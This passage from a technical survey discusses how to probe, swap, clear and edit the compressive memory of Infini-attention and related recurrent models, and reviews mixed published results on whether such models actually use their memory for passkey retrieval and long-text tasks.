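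φ makes every entry positive, so that argument does not carry over directly. If the entries of two keys are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the keys have a cosine similarity near 0 before φ but about 0.69 after it. A query that exactly matches one of 2,048 such keys would give the matching token only about 1.5 times the weight of any other, or 0.07% of the total. Training can make the keys much more selective, for instance by making most of their entries strongly negative. How selective they become in a trained model is an open question, so a vague reading is hard to interpret.

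An experiment on a related type of memory shows that a failed attempt to read a memory's contents can be misleading. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small model with two DeltaNet layers, each with a 64-by-64 memory matrix, to learn 32 new word pairs per text. Given one word, it chose the correct partner from the 32 words with 99.95% accuracy. Larson then queried the memories and trained linear probes to predict the partner's vector from the results. The predictions had an average cosine similarity of at most 0.17 with the correct vector, compared with about 0.11 for shuffled controls. A probe on the final hidden state reached 0.89.

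The first memory was still essential, since setting it to zero before the question reduced accuracy to between 0.02% and 3.4% (chance is 3.1%). Its output evidently needed further processing before a linear probe could read it, though Larson adds that other linear readouts might have succeeded.

### Swapping and clearing the memory

Activation patching suits Infini-attention well because, at a segment boundary, attention can use earlier text only through the matrices M and vectors z of all heads. Swapping all of them between two runs therefore replaces the entire earlier context.

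One can test the code by copying the complete memory from the end of text 1's second segment into a run on text 2, just before the third segment. The output should exactly match that of a normal run on the first two segments of text 1 followed by the third segment of text 2. Swapping the memory of only one head or layer can then show where the relevant information is. M and z have to be copied together, because a mismatched z rescales everything the memory returns.

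Under the plain rule, one can also remove a single segment by subtracting what it added to M and z. The removal is incomplete if the model retrieved something from that segment while processing later ones and stored the result. Under the delta rule, later additions depend on what the memory already held, so subtraction does not restore the memory to what it would have been without the segment.

Replacing the memory with one from another text avoids the problems of clearing it. Setting both M and z to zero makes the retrieval formula divide zero by zero. Setting only M to zero makes the memory return a zero vector, but the gate still scales down the local part, so a head with a gate of 0.9 would write only a tenth of its local result. That state may never occur in normal use once the memory has content. Setting the gate to zero restores the local part to full strength, which did not occur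 in training.

Hugging Face describes an informal test of clearing the memory. One of its models could continue earlier text exactly, but with the memory disabled it "generates trash". This shows that the model depends on the memory's output, but not that it depends on the information stored there.

*Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) separates two questions that such a test combines. Comparing a model's results with its memory intact to its results with the memory zeroed measures how much the model depends on the memory. To measure whether the memory is useful, the model has to be compared with one that has an equally large extra module but no access to the memory. A model can depend on its memory without benefiting from it if training has made it rely on the memory for something local text could supply.

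Editing other recurrent memories can steer a model's output. Paulo and colleagues took the average difference between the memories produced by contrasting prompts and added it to the memory of RWKV-v5, which is a matrix like Infini-attention's. When the contrasting prompts were "Use French" and "Write in English", the model responded to an English request for a story about dogs with a story in French.

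Young wrote directions calculated for particular tokens into three consecutive memory states of Qwen3.5-0.8B, at three times the size of the model's own additions. Among target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100 and 1,000, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. The published totals imply that targets from the other three groups tested never appeared, with or without the edit. No one seems to have published an experiment that swaps complete memories in an Infini-attention model.

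### How well the memory works

Decoding a memory tells us little if the model doesn't use it, and results differ widely on whether models do. Munkhdalai and colleagues report the strongest results. They added Infini-attention to a 1-billion-parameter model and tested whether it could find a passkey in a million tokens of filler. After 30,000 steps of further training on ordinary text, accuracy was 97% to 98% for passkeys near the end but at most 8% for those near the start or in the middle. After 400 more steps on the passkey task, using texts of only 5,000 tokens, accuracy was 94% to 100% at all three positions.

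The filler repeats the same few sentences, so the memory has far fewer distinct things to store than it would with a real document. In a second experiment, on whole books, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote better summaries as it received more of each book. It scored 18.5 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 17.2.

Hugging Face could not reproduce this reliability. Its first small model, with 200 million parameters, wrote text related to the earlier segment but did not reproduce the exact content. In one case, the second segment began with "_grad" and the model continued with a PyTorch tutorial, matching the first segment. Given "_grad" alone, it wrote about graduate education, so the topic must have come from the memory. When the team continued training Llama 3 8B with Infini-attention, the model could not find a passkey in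 an earlier segment.

About 95% of the gates stayed close to 0.5, and a simulation showed that the learning rate was too low for β to move more than 0.03 from its starting value of 0. With a higher learning rate for the gates, no weight decay on them and 16 short segments per text, the gates spread between 0 and 1, and about 10% of the heads had gates above 0.9. The model then found a passkey in one example and missed it in another. The team concluded that performance falls as the model compresses its memory more often, and recommended other methods for long texts.

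Huang and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models with and without the memory, then fine-tuned both on the passkey task. The table gives accuracy in percent for passkeys placed at the start of the text, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and at the end.

| Text length in tokens | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 88, 98, 99, 98, 99 | 95, 99, 99, 99, 100 |
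| 4,096 | 61, 96, 99, 69, 1 | 35, 59, 74, 57, 1 |
| 8,192 | 29, 90, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 74, 0, 0, 0 |
| 16,384 | 45, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 14, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to repeated compression, but that can't explain the last number in each list, which is for a passkey at the very end of the input. That passkey is next to the question, where local attention should reach it, yet both models fail to retrieve it from inputs of 4,096 tokens or more. There must be another cause, perhaps the position encodings or how the test cuts long inputs.

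The memory still gives a substantial advantage at 4,096 tokens. This is somewhat surprising because the median training document had 418 tokens and a segment had 1,024, so the memory was rarely useful during pretraining. The average gate was about 0.30.

Kesküll's models were smaller still and trained on short children's stories. The first layer's β settled at around 0.6 (a gate of about 0.65) with 32-token segments and around 0.1 (a gate of about 0.52) with longer ones. The 32-token model's heavier use of the memory brought no clear benefit. On SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tasks, the model scored 0.476 with the memory and 0.478 without it. The other benchmark tested grammar on pairs of single sentences, which hardly require a long memory.

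A high gate value is therefore weak evidence that the memory supplies anything useful, so it makes sense to swap memories between texts before trying to decode them. Kesküll and Hugging Face both released trained models that could be used for this.
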